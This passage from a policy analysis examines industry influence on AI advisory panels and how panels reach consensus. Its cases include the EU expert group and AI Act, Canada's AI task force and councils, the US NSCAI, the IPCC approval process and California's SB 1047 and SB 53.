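Some interviewees did not yet consider the prospect of future jobs in industry a major problem. Others expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, and two mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company.

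The counts show how many interviewees thought a channel was important, not how much effect it had. The interviewers showed people a list of channels before asking about them, which may have prompted some answers. They also did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Despite their worries, most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy. They feared weak or absent rules more than the older danger that big companies would use strict rules to shut out competitors. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation, so they would have struggled to agree on a standard for judging capture.

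In Brussels, industry has more access to policymakers than other groups do. One interviewee cited a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, which found that 77 per cent of the registered meetings senior European Commission figures held on AI in 2023 were with industry. The count does not show who sits on the Commission's expert groups, which might have a quite different balance, or whether the meetings changed anything.

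### What 249 instances of "capture" amount to

The largest count of industry influence on AI policy comes from Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through the market, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. They then recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

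To test the list, the team drew 25 articles at random from 100 on AI regulation and capture that researchers had collected for their own discussions. The other 75 articles it used were Reuters reports published around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. To find them, the team searched Google News, kept only Reuters stories with relevant words in their titles, such as "antitrust" or "OpenAI", removed those not about regulation and sampled the rest.

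How often a mechanism appears depends heavily on the source. Lobbying featured in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers collected but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. For officials who moved between government and industry, the figures were 24 and 5 per cent. Lobbying is hardly that rare. Reuters presumably reported little of it because it happens in private, whereas lawsuits over copyright or competition are public. The count is therefore a poor guide to which mechanisms matter most.

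Two people coded each of the 100 articles separately. They recorded exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled differences by discussion and dropped the cases on which they could not agree. This made the final list more careful, but another team might still produce a different one.

The larger difficulty is the word "capture", because by Carpenter and Moss's standard most of the 27 mechanisms are ways capture might come about. A private meeting with a minister may change nothing. A company that breaks a privacy law has not necessarily influenced the people who wrote it. One mechanism, a government's adoption of the industry's arguments, need not involve any action by a company. Birhane and colleagues call on policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency, but they say they did not measure how much capture occurs or how the mechanisms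 affect regulation, so their study is more useful as a list of things to look for.

One of Birhane and colleagues' examples is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which fills in the details of the AI Act. Companies took part in the drafting, and critics cited in the paper say that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. This shift could be measured by comparing the successive drafts with the Act's stated aim of a high level of protection for fundamental rights. To show that companies caused the shift, somebody would have to trace the changes to particular companies' demands and rule out other causes, such as pressure from national governments or doubts about whether the Act allowed the stronger version.

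### What would a panel lose without industry's experts?

AI companies hold the most advanced models and much of the knowledge about them. That is the objection to the simplest defence against industry influence, which would be to keep company employees, and everyone whom companies pay, off AI panels. Wei and colleagues accept part of this argument and regard some industry participation as desirable, because it gives governments technical expertise and a view of systems they could not otherwise examine. One interviewee recalled a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. Their evidence included both useful information and points that suited the company.

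Excluding experts with conflicts of interest can deprive a committee of relevant expertise. One FDA drug committee had no cardiologist present when it considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. But Lurie and colleagues found that on 7 of the 16 drug committees, members had industry ties in no more than 20 per cent of appearances, which suggests that the FDA could usually find qualified people without ties. Neither they nor Khan and colleagues measured whether committees with fewer ties gave better or worse advice.

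That matters because the members with ties may also be the ones who know most. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a study of the same committees, makes this point and uses members' votes to estimate each one's skill separately from their bias. If members with ties are more skilled, banning them removes knowledge along with bias. A direct check would be to see whose votes looked right years later, after doctors had used the drugs on many more patients.

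Excluding experts with industry ties would probably deprive panels of more expertise in AI than in medicine. For most diseases, many specialists work in hospitals and do not depend on any one drug company. In AI, academics often need companies' computing power to do research on large models, and one person interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that few credible leaders on AI policy were independent of the industry.

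But expertise is different from access to a company's information. Current engineers at AI companies and those who left recently can both explain how developers train and test models in general. Only the company can release the results of its own tests, and a seat on a panel does not oblige it to. A panel can also question company staff without making them members, as the FDA's committees do with drug makers. AI safety institutes negotiate access to models directly with the companies.

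A company is more likely to share what it knows if it has something to gain. *Regulatory capture and quality*, a formal model by Tai, distinguishes two ways an industry can move an official towards its position. It can simply lobby, or it can fund research that also reduces uncertainty about the right policy. The industry would have no reason to pay for the research if nothing could move the official, so in the model, complete immunity from industry influence is not always best for the public.

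An industry has little reason to produce evidence for an official who already agrees with it. Tai (2019) examined cases involving two US financial regulators and a 1984 law on hazardous waste. When regulation started further from what the industry wanted, companies supplied more information, and the final policy was also further from their wishes. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, and the companies chose what information to produce. They also faced a real threat, because the government could impose binding rules. A panel that can only make recommendations poses less of a threat, unless companies expect the government to act on its advice.

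## Is panel advice reasoned out or bargained?

Company employees, academics and officials on the same panel rarely start from a shared view, but the sponsor usually wants a single report. The text they agree on is evidence about the subject if they persuaded each other, but if they bargained, it mainly shows what each member would accept.

### From disagreement to one text

The secretariat, whose staff may answer to the sponsor, usually writes the first draft. A member who dislikes a paragraph has to propose a change and win support for it, so the first draft tends to survive wherever nobody cares enough to object. A panel that decides by majority can outvote objectors. Consensus in practice means that nobody objects strongly enough to block the text, so a panel that requires it may have to give each objector something.

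A German committee on nuclear waste storage, which sat from 2014 to 2016, used most of the methods for arriving at a single text. Krick (2021), in *Dealing with the epistemic-democratic tension in policy-making*, studied it through interviews, documents and observation of its work. The committee had to set criteria and a procedure for choosing a site. Germans had fought since the late 1970s over the government's original choice, Gorleben. The committee had 34 members: two chairs, 16 representatives of political parties and state governments, eight researchers, and eight members from environmental groups, churches, industry and trade unions.

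| Method | What the committee did |
|---|---|
| Neutral wording | Neither ruled out Gorleben nor gave it priority |
| Dropping a topic | Left the question of who would pay to another commission |
| Delay | Postponed heated debates or sent them to a subgroup |
| Restricted voting | Gave formal votes only to the researchers and the interest groups, and settled disputed points by a two-thirds majority |
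| Minority statements | Let members dissent from any part of the report |
| Approval as a package | Adopted the report as a whole, which left room for silent disagreement |

The committee described the result as a consensus, although one of its 16 voting members, from Germany's largest environmental association, refused to approve the report.

The debates were respectful and members gave many reasons, but very few changed their original positions. Krick infers that they were bargaining even as they argued. That is plausible, although a member can keep a position on Gorleben and still learn something about geology. An earlier group made up only of scientists had also made very similar proposals, which the government of the day did not carry out. The negotiation therefore seems to have added political support more than knowledge. Parliament wrote the committee's proposals into law with minimal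 changes, and only one party voted against them. The compromise also brought a few late political amendments, which left the report slightly inconsistent.

When a panel approves its report as a whole, unanimous support can hide a trade. Suppose a panel has three doctors, three hospital managers and three people from software companies. Each group wants one paragraph that the other two dislike, and it values its own paragraph at 3 points and each of the others at −1. If the panel voted on the paragraphs one at a time, each would lose by six votes to three. But the whole report is worth 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point to every group, so all nine members endorse it.

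Outsiders can look for several signs of how a panel reached agreement.

| Where to look | Sign of persuasion | Sign of bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Members' positions | Some members change their minds, even at a cost to their own side | Almost everyone ends where they started |
| Concessions | Each follows new evidence on the same point | Concessions on unrelated points arrive together |
| Wording | Vague only where the evidence is weak | Vague where interests conflict, even if the evidence is good |
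| Numbers | Others can repeat the calculation | The figure lies between two opening demands |
| After publication | Members defend the text as their own view | Members go back to their earlier demands |

None of these signs is conclusive. A number between two demands may happen to be the best estimate, and members may stop objecting because they are tired. An observer also needs drafts or records of the meetings. The German committee published recordings of its sessions, but most Norwegian commissions meet in private and publish no minutes, according to *Science Advice in an Environment of Trust* (Gundersen and Holst, 2022).

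### Negotiated expertise

In *Negotiated expertise in policy-making* (2015), Krick examined committees that combine academics, officials and interest groups, and argued that they meet the need for both technical knowledge and public acceptance. Negotiated expertise is the advice that such a committee agrees on. In *Governance by Hybrid Advisory Committees* (2021), Krick and Holst compared temporary committees in Norway, Germany and the European Union. They found the same three-way mix and stress on consensus in all three systems, although scholars had often treated this way of making policy as typically Nordic. People in these systems judge a committee's advice partly by its intellectual quality and partly by how many viewpoints it brings together.

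Broad agreement among affected groups can reasonably count in favour of a panel's advice, since a trade union may know how a rule would work on a factory floor and a ministry may know whether anyone could enforce it. It is a poorer test of a factual claim, because every group could accept a wrong estimate of how often a medical AI system misses tumours.

A panel can also publish its disagreements instead of negotiating them away. Krick's other case was a German dialogue on climate policy in 2015 and 2016, in which citizens, interest groups, municipalities and state governments considered almost 100 proposals. The interest groups insisted on recording their own position on each one. Only about half the proposals had more or less general support, and these were often the vaguer ones. The environment ministry put several of the bolder ideas, including one to cut meat consumption, into a draft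 plan, but other ministries and business lobbies had them removed.

This gave readers a more honest picture of who wanted what, but the nuclear committee had far more effect on the law. Consensus was probably not the only reason, since the dialogue had to share out the costs of cutting emissions, while the nuclear committee only had to agree on a procedure. Political parties also sat on the committee but not in the dialogue.

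In *Expertisation or Greater Representation?*, Christensen and Hesstvedt (2018) examined more than 1,500 Norwegian commissions from 1972 to 2016. They found a marked rise in academic members, while the representation of interest groups held steady or fell. Academics also chair more commissions than they used to. The other Nordic countries did not all follow, so the Norwegian trend does not show a general move from bargaining to science. In *Experts in governance* (2025), Christensen, Hesstvedt and colleagues used data on over 6,700 commissions and 73,000 members in Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Finland between 1971 and 2018. They found that the role of academics developed in different directions, although the four countries faced similar pressures. They attribute this to differences in how each country adapted its commissions.

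Having more academics on a panel does not necessarily reduce bargaining. *A Hidden Epistocracy on Public Committees?*, a conference paper on 256 Norwegian reports from 1996 to 2009, found that academics dissented significantly less often than other members. They may have won more of the arguments, since they are used to debating evidence and have no organisation to answer to. They may also have wanted to look neutral, or have cared less about the outcome. Ministries' preference for academics who share their views could also explain the pattern. Comparing the academics' early proposals with the final reports would help to separate these explanations.

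### How governments approve climate summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) separates its scientific assessment from its negotiated text. Scientists write a long report, which governments accept without debating every line. Governments then approve a short summary for policymakers sentence by sentence and by consensus, with the scientists in the room. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* describes the IPCC still using this procedure.

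De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that the chair treats delegates' silence on a sentence as consent. If a few delegates remain dissatisfied with the sentence, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If there are many, the chair sets up a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that fails too, the disagreement can be recorded in a footnote or the minutes, or the governments can agree to delete the passage.

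IPCC authors have some power of their own, because the panel would face severe criticism if governments changed a statement without the authors' agreement. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign. De Pryck describes the process overall as "much arguing, a great deal of compromising and some bargaining".

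In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared drafts of eight IPCC summaries with the versions governments approved. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 per cent. Changes to sensitive passages in the 2013 and 2014 summaries varied much more.

| Passage | Words in the draft | Words after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 |
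| Apparent pause in warming | 54 | 128 |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation to cut emissions | 677 | 233 |
| Box in the synthesis report on the UN climate convention's objective | 156 | 0 |

Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on climate impacts. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the meeting, mostly in response to governments' written comments, and these were mainly about clarity, rigour and explanation. The other 288 were made during the meeting and more often concerned policy relevance, additional examples and the balance or emphasis of a judgement. On these figures, most of the editing looks like ordinary improvement.

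This is the most detailed evidence available on the process, but it comes from people who took part. One of the researchers, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the group that produced the summary on impacts. An outsider might have classified some of the changes in "emphasis" as political. Word counts do not depend on judgement, but they cannot show whether the extra words clarified a finding or blunted it.

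The deletions are easier to interpret. The 2014 summary on cutting emissions lost three whole figures and ten figure panels that showed emissions by region or by countries' income. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and several did not want an approved scientific text to suggest who should cut the most. Inside Climate News reported in *Corporate Interests 'Watered Down' the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* that delegates at a 2023 meeting, which ran two days late, lobbied to weaken passages on fossil fuels and meat and to strengthen those on carbon capture.

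Some political objections challenge how a summary presents the problem rather than the science behind it. Hughes, in *The Politics of Approval*, calculated that 34 per cent of the summaries' drafters in the last two rounds of reports came from the United States, Germany and Britain. For many developing countries, the approval meeting is the best chance to challenge the drafters' presentation. Grouping countries by income, for example, implies something about which of them should act. Still, deleting the figures left readers of the summary with less information and did not correct the grouping.

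In return, governments get a text they have all approved, which makes it hard for any of them to dispute the findings in climate negotiations. The IPCC (2024) says their endorsement underpins the report's authority. But approving a summary commits a government to little. After approving the summary of a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States put on record that it did not endorse all the findings. At that year's UN climate conference, it then joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report. Campaigners have made more use of the approval by citing the summaries as evidence in court.

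### The EU's expert group on AI

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. Its 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, counted only four ethicists in the group.

Metzinger worked on the "red lines", a list of things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. It covered lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people can no longer understand or control. In March 2019, a few weeks before the guidelines were published, Metzinger (2019) told an audience at the European Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry dominated the guidelines. The published text discussed some of the same uses as "critical concerns".

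Metzinger says that the group's chair, a former president of Nokia, asked for the word "non-negotiable" to be removed, and that industry members then insisted on removing "red lines" too. Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope, had the term removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. A section on the long-term risks of very intelligent systems also disappeared.

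After publication, Metzinger, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, accused industry of cultivating debates about ethics to delay binding law. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped draft passages the group left out, agreed with this criticism. Both had lost the argument inside the group, so their accounts need checking against the drafts. But Pachl's account supports Metzinger's on the main point, and the change in wording is public.

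Metzinger himself partly answered the charge by calling the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject, in a passage reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Luciano Floridi, another philosopher in the group, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they gave a clear benchmark for judging AI systems. The guidelines were only the first of the group's main reports. According to Agence Europe, the group recommended in June 2019 that the EU govern AI according to risk and map the laws that already applied. The same recommendations included a ban on the mass-scale scoring of individuals, which suggests that industry did not block every prohibition.

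The episode resembles bargaining in that a softer phrase replaced a hard one without any new evidence about the dangers. But neither Metzinger nor Pachl described a concession that the critics received in exchange. The change seems to reflect the power of objectors in a group that wants every member to endorse its report.

### From the guidelines to the AI Act

At first the group seemed to have had little effect. The Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020, and two months later two of the group's members, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, four years after the group finished its work.

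The preamble to the Act recalls the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI and describes them as non-binding principles:

- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

Several of the requirements appear in the articles of the Act as legal duties. This is better evidence than a mention in the preamble, which could be merely symbolic.

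| Subject | What the 2024 Act does | Evidence of the group's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight, robustness, data governance, transparency | Imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems | Strong: the Commission said it had derived these duties from the guidelines |
| Environmental well-being | Leaves it mostly to voluntary codes | Weak |
| Social scoring | Bans it for public bodies and companies | Moderate: the group had recommended a ban, but so had others |
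| Lethal autonomous weapons | Exempts military uses | None |
| Loss of human control | Makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks | Weak: the group had dropped its section on the subject |

The Commission made its statement about the guidelines when it proposed the Act in 2021, and added that more than 350 organisations had tested them. It had a reason to present its proposal as the product of expert work and wide testing, so the statement also served as legitimation. But the overlap is specific and the guidelines came first, so delayed influence is the most likely explanation for these duties.

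The group probably had less to do with the decision to legislate. EU leaders had asked the Commission for a European approach to AI in October 2017, before the group existed. Ursula von der Leyen promised a law in July 2019, while seeking parliament's support to become Commission president. The idea of regulating by risk was already familiar from EU product-safety law, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed a version for algorithms in October 2019.

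The Commission's proposal for the Act banned four practices: harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities, and live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions. The final Act bans eight. The European Parliament had pressed in 2023 for the additions, which cover some predictions of who will commit a crime, the mass collection of facial images from the internet, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the use of biometric data to infer traits such as religion. Digital-rights groups had campaigned for years against several of these uses.

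Metzinger's red lines may have helped make prohibition a respectable option, but only the ban on social scoring can be traced to them with any confidence. Even there, China's experiments with social credit had made the practice notorious in Europe before the group met. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were still working on the Act, influenced the rules on the most capable models more than the red lines did.

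## What have national AI advisory councils achieved?

The EU's expert group had a visible influence on the AI Act because legislation was coming. Most national councils have instead advised on strategies, which consist largely of spending plans and statements of intent and are harder to compare with the advice than a law is.

| Council | Who set the questions | Who chose the members | Who wrote the text | Was the advice published? | What followed |
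|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI Strategy Task Force (2025–26) | The AI minister, by theme | The AI minister | Each member; the ministry wrote the summary | Yes, in full | A strategy without AI-specific regulation |
| Canada's National Council on AI (from October 2026) | The prime minister takes an active part | The prime minister | Too early to say | Too early to say | Too early to say |
| US National Security Commission on AI (2018–21) | Congress | Congressional leaders and two cabinet secretaries | The commission and its own staff | Yes, but a court had to open its meetings | Congress enacted some of it |
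| California's working group (2024–25) | The governor | The governor | The academics who led it, with colleagues | Yes, as a draft and a final report | A state law, SB 53 |
| Britain's Responsible AI Advisory Panel (from 2026) | The panel agreed its first priorities at a meeting with a minister and officials | The government | Too early to say | Officials have promised minutes | Too early to say |

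### Canada's 30-day task force

The council that Carney launched in October 2026 is at least the fourth AI council that Canada's Liberal government has appointed, by BNN Bloomberg's count. The first dates from May 2019, when the government named Bengio and Foteini Agrafioti, the chief science officer of the Royal Bank of Canada, its co-chairs (Government of Canada, 2019).

That council still exists, and the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), is involved in every stage of its work. Under ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the minister appoints the members and co-chairs. ISED staff act as the secretariat and may direct the programme of work and prepare draft reports. The council cannot publish a report until ISED approves it. The secretariat also writes ISED's *Meeting summaries*, which cover the council's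 meetings since November 2021.

The Canadian government wanted faster advice for its new AI strategy. In September 2025 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a task force and gave it 30 days. Each member was to consult their own networks and report on one of eight themes. One theme, "Scaling our champions and attracting investment", presupposed that Canada should back particular companies, before anyone had advised on whether it should.

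Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told The Canadian Press that the membership was "skewed towards industry voices". The economist Joel Blit agreed that it seemed so, but liked the government's urgency because Canada had been slow to adopt AI. A spokesperson for Solomon called the group diverse, and it did include a union researcher and the head of the First Nations Technology Council.

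According to ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*, four of the 28 members worked on safety and public trust. One was the chief AI officer of Cohere, a Toronto company that develops large language models. Another was a law student. Scassa's *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* recounts that the government added the student after Black scholars complained that the task force had no Black members. Tech Policy Press published another complaint that many members from outside industry receive substantial funding from large AI companies and Silicon Valley foundations.

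Some critics thought the government had already made up its mind. Scassa, in *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*, described the process as "a mad rush to a largely predetermined conclusion". An open letter signed by researchers at the Citizen Lab (2025) called it a "facade for manufacturing consent", and its signatories organised their own consultation.

The members' reports were franker than these critics might have expected. *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, BetaKit's review of all 348 pages, found members agreeing that Canada is strong in AI research, weak at commercialising it and short of computing capacity. They disagreed about remedies, above all regulation. Daniel Debow, chair of the pro-growth group Build Canada, wanted light rules and opposed reviving a failed AI bill, while Mary Wells, an engineering dean, wanted an independent regulator and "red lines"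 for uses that are too dangerous.

The ministry's summary, which officials prepared with the help of four AI models, one of them Cohere's, left out most of this disagreement. Michael Geist, also a law professor at Ottawa, compared the summary with the original reports in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026). He found that it presented trust as a settled objective, although the experts had disagreed about how to regulate. It also left out their complaints about slow procurement and their doubts about grants. Geist used two chatbots to summarise the reports, which is a weak method on its own, but BetaKit's human reader also found conflicting proposals.

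The ministry published the experts' full reports alongside its summary, which made this comparison possible, and Scassa credits the government for publishing them. A secretariat that controls the summary has much less power over a panel's message when anyone can read what the members wrote.

### Did the task force change the strategy?

Solomon had promised the strategy by the end of 2025, but the government released it on 4 June 2026. Several of its measures resemble proposals by task force members.

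| What members proposed | What the strategy does |
|---|---|
| "AI Mission Canada" programmes, for example to cut hospital waiting times (Cari Covent); five "moonshot" projects (Ajay Agrawal) | Creates an AI Missions Program, starting with $200 million for health |
| National champions such as Cohere (Patrick Pichette) | Treats Canadian foundation models as strategic assets and features Cohere |
| A $2 billion growth fund for AI start-ups (Michael Serbinis) | Creates a $500 million fund that can buy stakes in companies |
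| Government purchases instead of grants (Sonia Sennik) | Makes the government an "anchor customer", but keeps many programmes |
| A coalition of middle powers on AI (Sam Ramadori) | Expands an alliance that Canada and Germany launched in February 2026 |
| An independent regulator and banned uses (Mary Wells) | Plans no AI-specific regulation |

The champions would probably have been in the strategy whatever the task force had written, because the government was already moving toward industrial policy. Its 2024 budget had set aside $2.4 billion for AI, mostly for computing, and in December 2024 it had committed up to $240 million to Cohere. It had also chosen the themes. If the table is used to measure preference attainment, members who wanted industrial policy would therefore score high and those who wanted regulation would score low, but the difference would not necessarily reflect their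 influence.

The missions programme is a more likely example of influence, because its name and first subject both closely match Covent's proposal. But "missions" is a common term in innovation policy, and officials could have chosen it independently. Comparing drafts of the strategy from before and after the reports arrived would settle the question.

On regulation, the government took the side of members such as Debow. Geist (2026), in *AI for All, Details to Follow*, observed that the government put off many hard choices and intended to rely partly on updated privacy rules. Taylor Owen, a task force member who had proposed a digital safety commission, called the result "an AI adoption strategy" and said it was precise about money for computing but vague about protections (Osman 2026, *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn*). A technology lobby group replied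 that good rules take time. Another task force member, Arvind Gupta, thought the public's growing worry about safety partly explained the delay. If so, events after the task force reported may have mattered as much as its advice.

In the opening message of ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the minister cites the 28 experts and more than 11,000 public submissions and says the strategy "reflects their voices". This is legitimation in Boswell's sense, and the minister's claim is only partly accurate because the experts disagreed with each other.

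### The prime minister's council

Carney's National Council on AI began work four months after the government adopted the strategy. Its 13 members come mainly from research, finance and government.

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| AI research and governance | Yoshua Bengio (LawZero), Sanja Fidler (University of Toronto, formerly Nvidia), Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins University), Valérie Pisano (Mila, a research institute) |
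| Investment and banking | Ajay Agrawal (Intrepid Growth Partners and University of Toronto), John Graham (CPP Investments, a pension fund manager), Jordan Jacobs (Radical Ventures), Louis Vachon (formerly National Bank of Canada) |
| Technology and consulting | Eric Lamarre (McKinsey), Michelle Zatlyn (Cloudflare) |
| Government and politics | Patrick Pichette (Digital Transformation Agency, formerly Inovia Capital), Thomas Pitfield (senator, formerly Carney's principal secretary), Jody Thomas (formerly national security adviser) |

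The Prime Minister of Canada asked the council to advise on how the strategy should evolve, including how to speed up adoption, foster national champions and build computing infrastructure under Canadian control. The government has already chosen these aims, so here the council resembles the invented X-ray panel, which could advise on how to do something but not on whether to do it. The council's remit on safety and democracy is more open. The government has also promised to keep revising the strategy, so members have a chance to change it.

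Carney's role in setting the agenda could help or hinder the advisers. The Prime Minister's Office said he was involved because the work was urgent and departments' mandates overlapped. A prime minister can resolve a dispute between the industry ministry and another ministry, whereas a council that reports to the industry minister can do little about it. But his role also lets him keep awkward subjects off the agenda.

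Several members have a stake in the strategy they advise on. The strategy names Cohere and LawZero, Bengio's non-profit safety laboratory, as Canada's two organisations at the frontier of AI. Jacobs is a founding investor in Cohere and sits on its board, according to the University of Toronto's *Jordan Jacobs on AI’s ‘profound’ implications, responsible development*. LawZero lists Pisano among its own appointees, and the strategy gives $130 million to commercialisation programmes at Canada's national AI institutes, including Mila. Pichette recommended supporting Cohere while he was a partner at Inovia Capital, which had invested in the company. Pichette and Agrawal are the two members who also served on the task force (Nichols, 2026, *Federal government launches new national AI council*).

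None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The strategy came before the council, and Canada has so few leading AI organisations that a panel without ties to any of them would lack much of the country's expertise. But the new council needs a conflict-of-interest rule more than the 2019 council did, because its advice on which champions to support could now be worth a great deal of money to its members' organisations. The 2019 council's terms require members to step aside when they have a conflict and require the minutes to record it.

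Other critics object to who is missing from the council. AI by All's open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, acknowledges the members' expertise but says the council has no dedicated seats for labour, Indigenous peoples, disability groups or community organisations. The government answers that the council adds to its other advisers. ISED says it will build on the 2019 council and the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group. Bengio chairs the advisory group, which The Logic reported includes researchers who have worked at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind.

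In November 2026 the government added a 12-member council on AI and culture. Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026) names people from the Directors Guild, publishers' associations and the First Nations Information Governance Centre. This meets part of the criticism, but they will advise on applying the strategy to the cultural sector, not on the computing, investment and safety questions that go to the prime minister's council.

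### The US commission and its chair

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was more independent of the executive than any of the Canadian bodies. Congress created it in a 2018 defence law and wrote its mandate. Leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the other three. The commission also had its own staff.

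The commission's chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and other commissioners came from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair. The commission urged the government to spend far more on AI, which would tend to benefit such investors. More spending would also serve the aim Congress had set of keeping the United States ahead in a technology with military uses, so it is impossible to tell from the advice alone whose interest came first.

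The commission at first worked largely in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued it in September 2019. In December a federal judge, Trevor McFadden, ruled that the commission had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2020 McFadden ruled that FACA applied too, so the commission had to open its meetings and publish its records. By then it had been working for more than a year and had sent Congress an interim report.

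The commission supplied draft legislation with its recommendations, which made them easy for Congress to adopt. The defence law for 2021 created two bodies that the commission had recommended: a steering committee on emerging technology at the Pentagon and a task force to plan a national computing resource for AI researchers. The steering committee is good evidence of the commission's influence, because few people outside the defence world were asking for it. The task force is weaker evidence, because Stanford and other universities had also campaigned for a research computing resource.

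When a law matches an advisory body's recommendation, it is easy to overstate that body's influence. The commission's final report, in March 2021, proposed a 40 per cent tax credit for building semiconductor factories, and Congress enacted a 25 per cent credit in 2022. But members of Congress had already introduced a bill with a 40 per cent credit in June 2020, so the commission probably added support to a proposal that already had powerful sponsors. Congress did not take up some of the commission's more original ideas, such as a new academy to train civil servants in digital skills.

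### Later American councils

Other American AI boards did not last as long. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed an AI Safety and Security Board of 22 members, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. That November it published guidance on using AI in critical infrastructure. Two months later the new administration ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees.

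President Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in January 2025 but named its first 13 members only in March 2026. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle, the investor Marc Andreessen and the physicist John Martinis. The administration had published its main AI policy, the AI Action Plan, in July 2025, so these members could not have shaped it as a council. Any advice to change the plan would come from a council co-chaired by two of the officials who signed it, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks.

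### California's test of influence

California offers the best test of an AI panel's influence, because legislators wrote one bill before the panel reported and another afterwards. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that it singled out large and expensive models, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The same day, he announced a group of experts to advise on a better approach.

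The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

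| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | June 2025 report | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers publish them | Favours more disclosure | Large developers publish them |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 72 hours | Favours a reporting system | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Favours protection | Protected |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | Favours independent evaluation and legal protection for evaluators | Developers disclose any outside evaluation, but need not have one |
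| Models covered | By computing power and training cost | Computing power as a first filter; wary of thresholds based on company size | By computing power, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Duty to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down | Yes | Not recommended | No |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Not a main recommendation | Planned |

About half of the report overlaps with SB 53 (last two columns), but almost everything in SB 53 was already in the vetoed SB 1047, so the overlap does not show that the legislature adopted the report's proposals. Wiener had also put the whistleblower protections and the computing cluster into SB 53 before the draft report appeared, so they cannot have come from the report.

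The timing is stronger evidence of the panel's influence on the provisions for safety plans and incident reports. Wiener added these to the bill in July 2025, three weeks after the final report, and said the changes would put the panel's recommendations into law. The panel did not invent the provisions, but it made them respectable again after a veto. It also gave Governor Newsom, who had objected to a focus on the largest models, a reason to sign a law with much the same focus. If his original objection was sincere, this counts as influence by the standard Meza uses in the supercomputer case.

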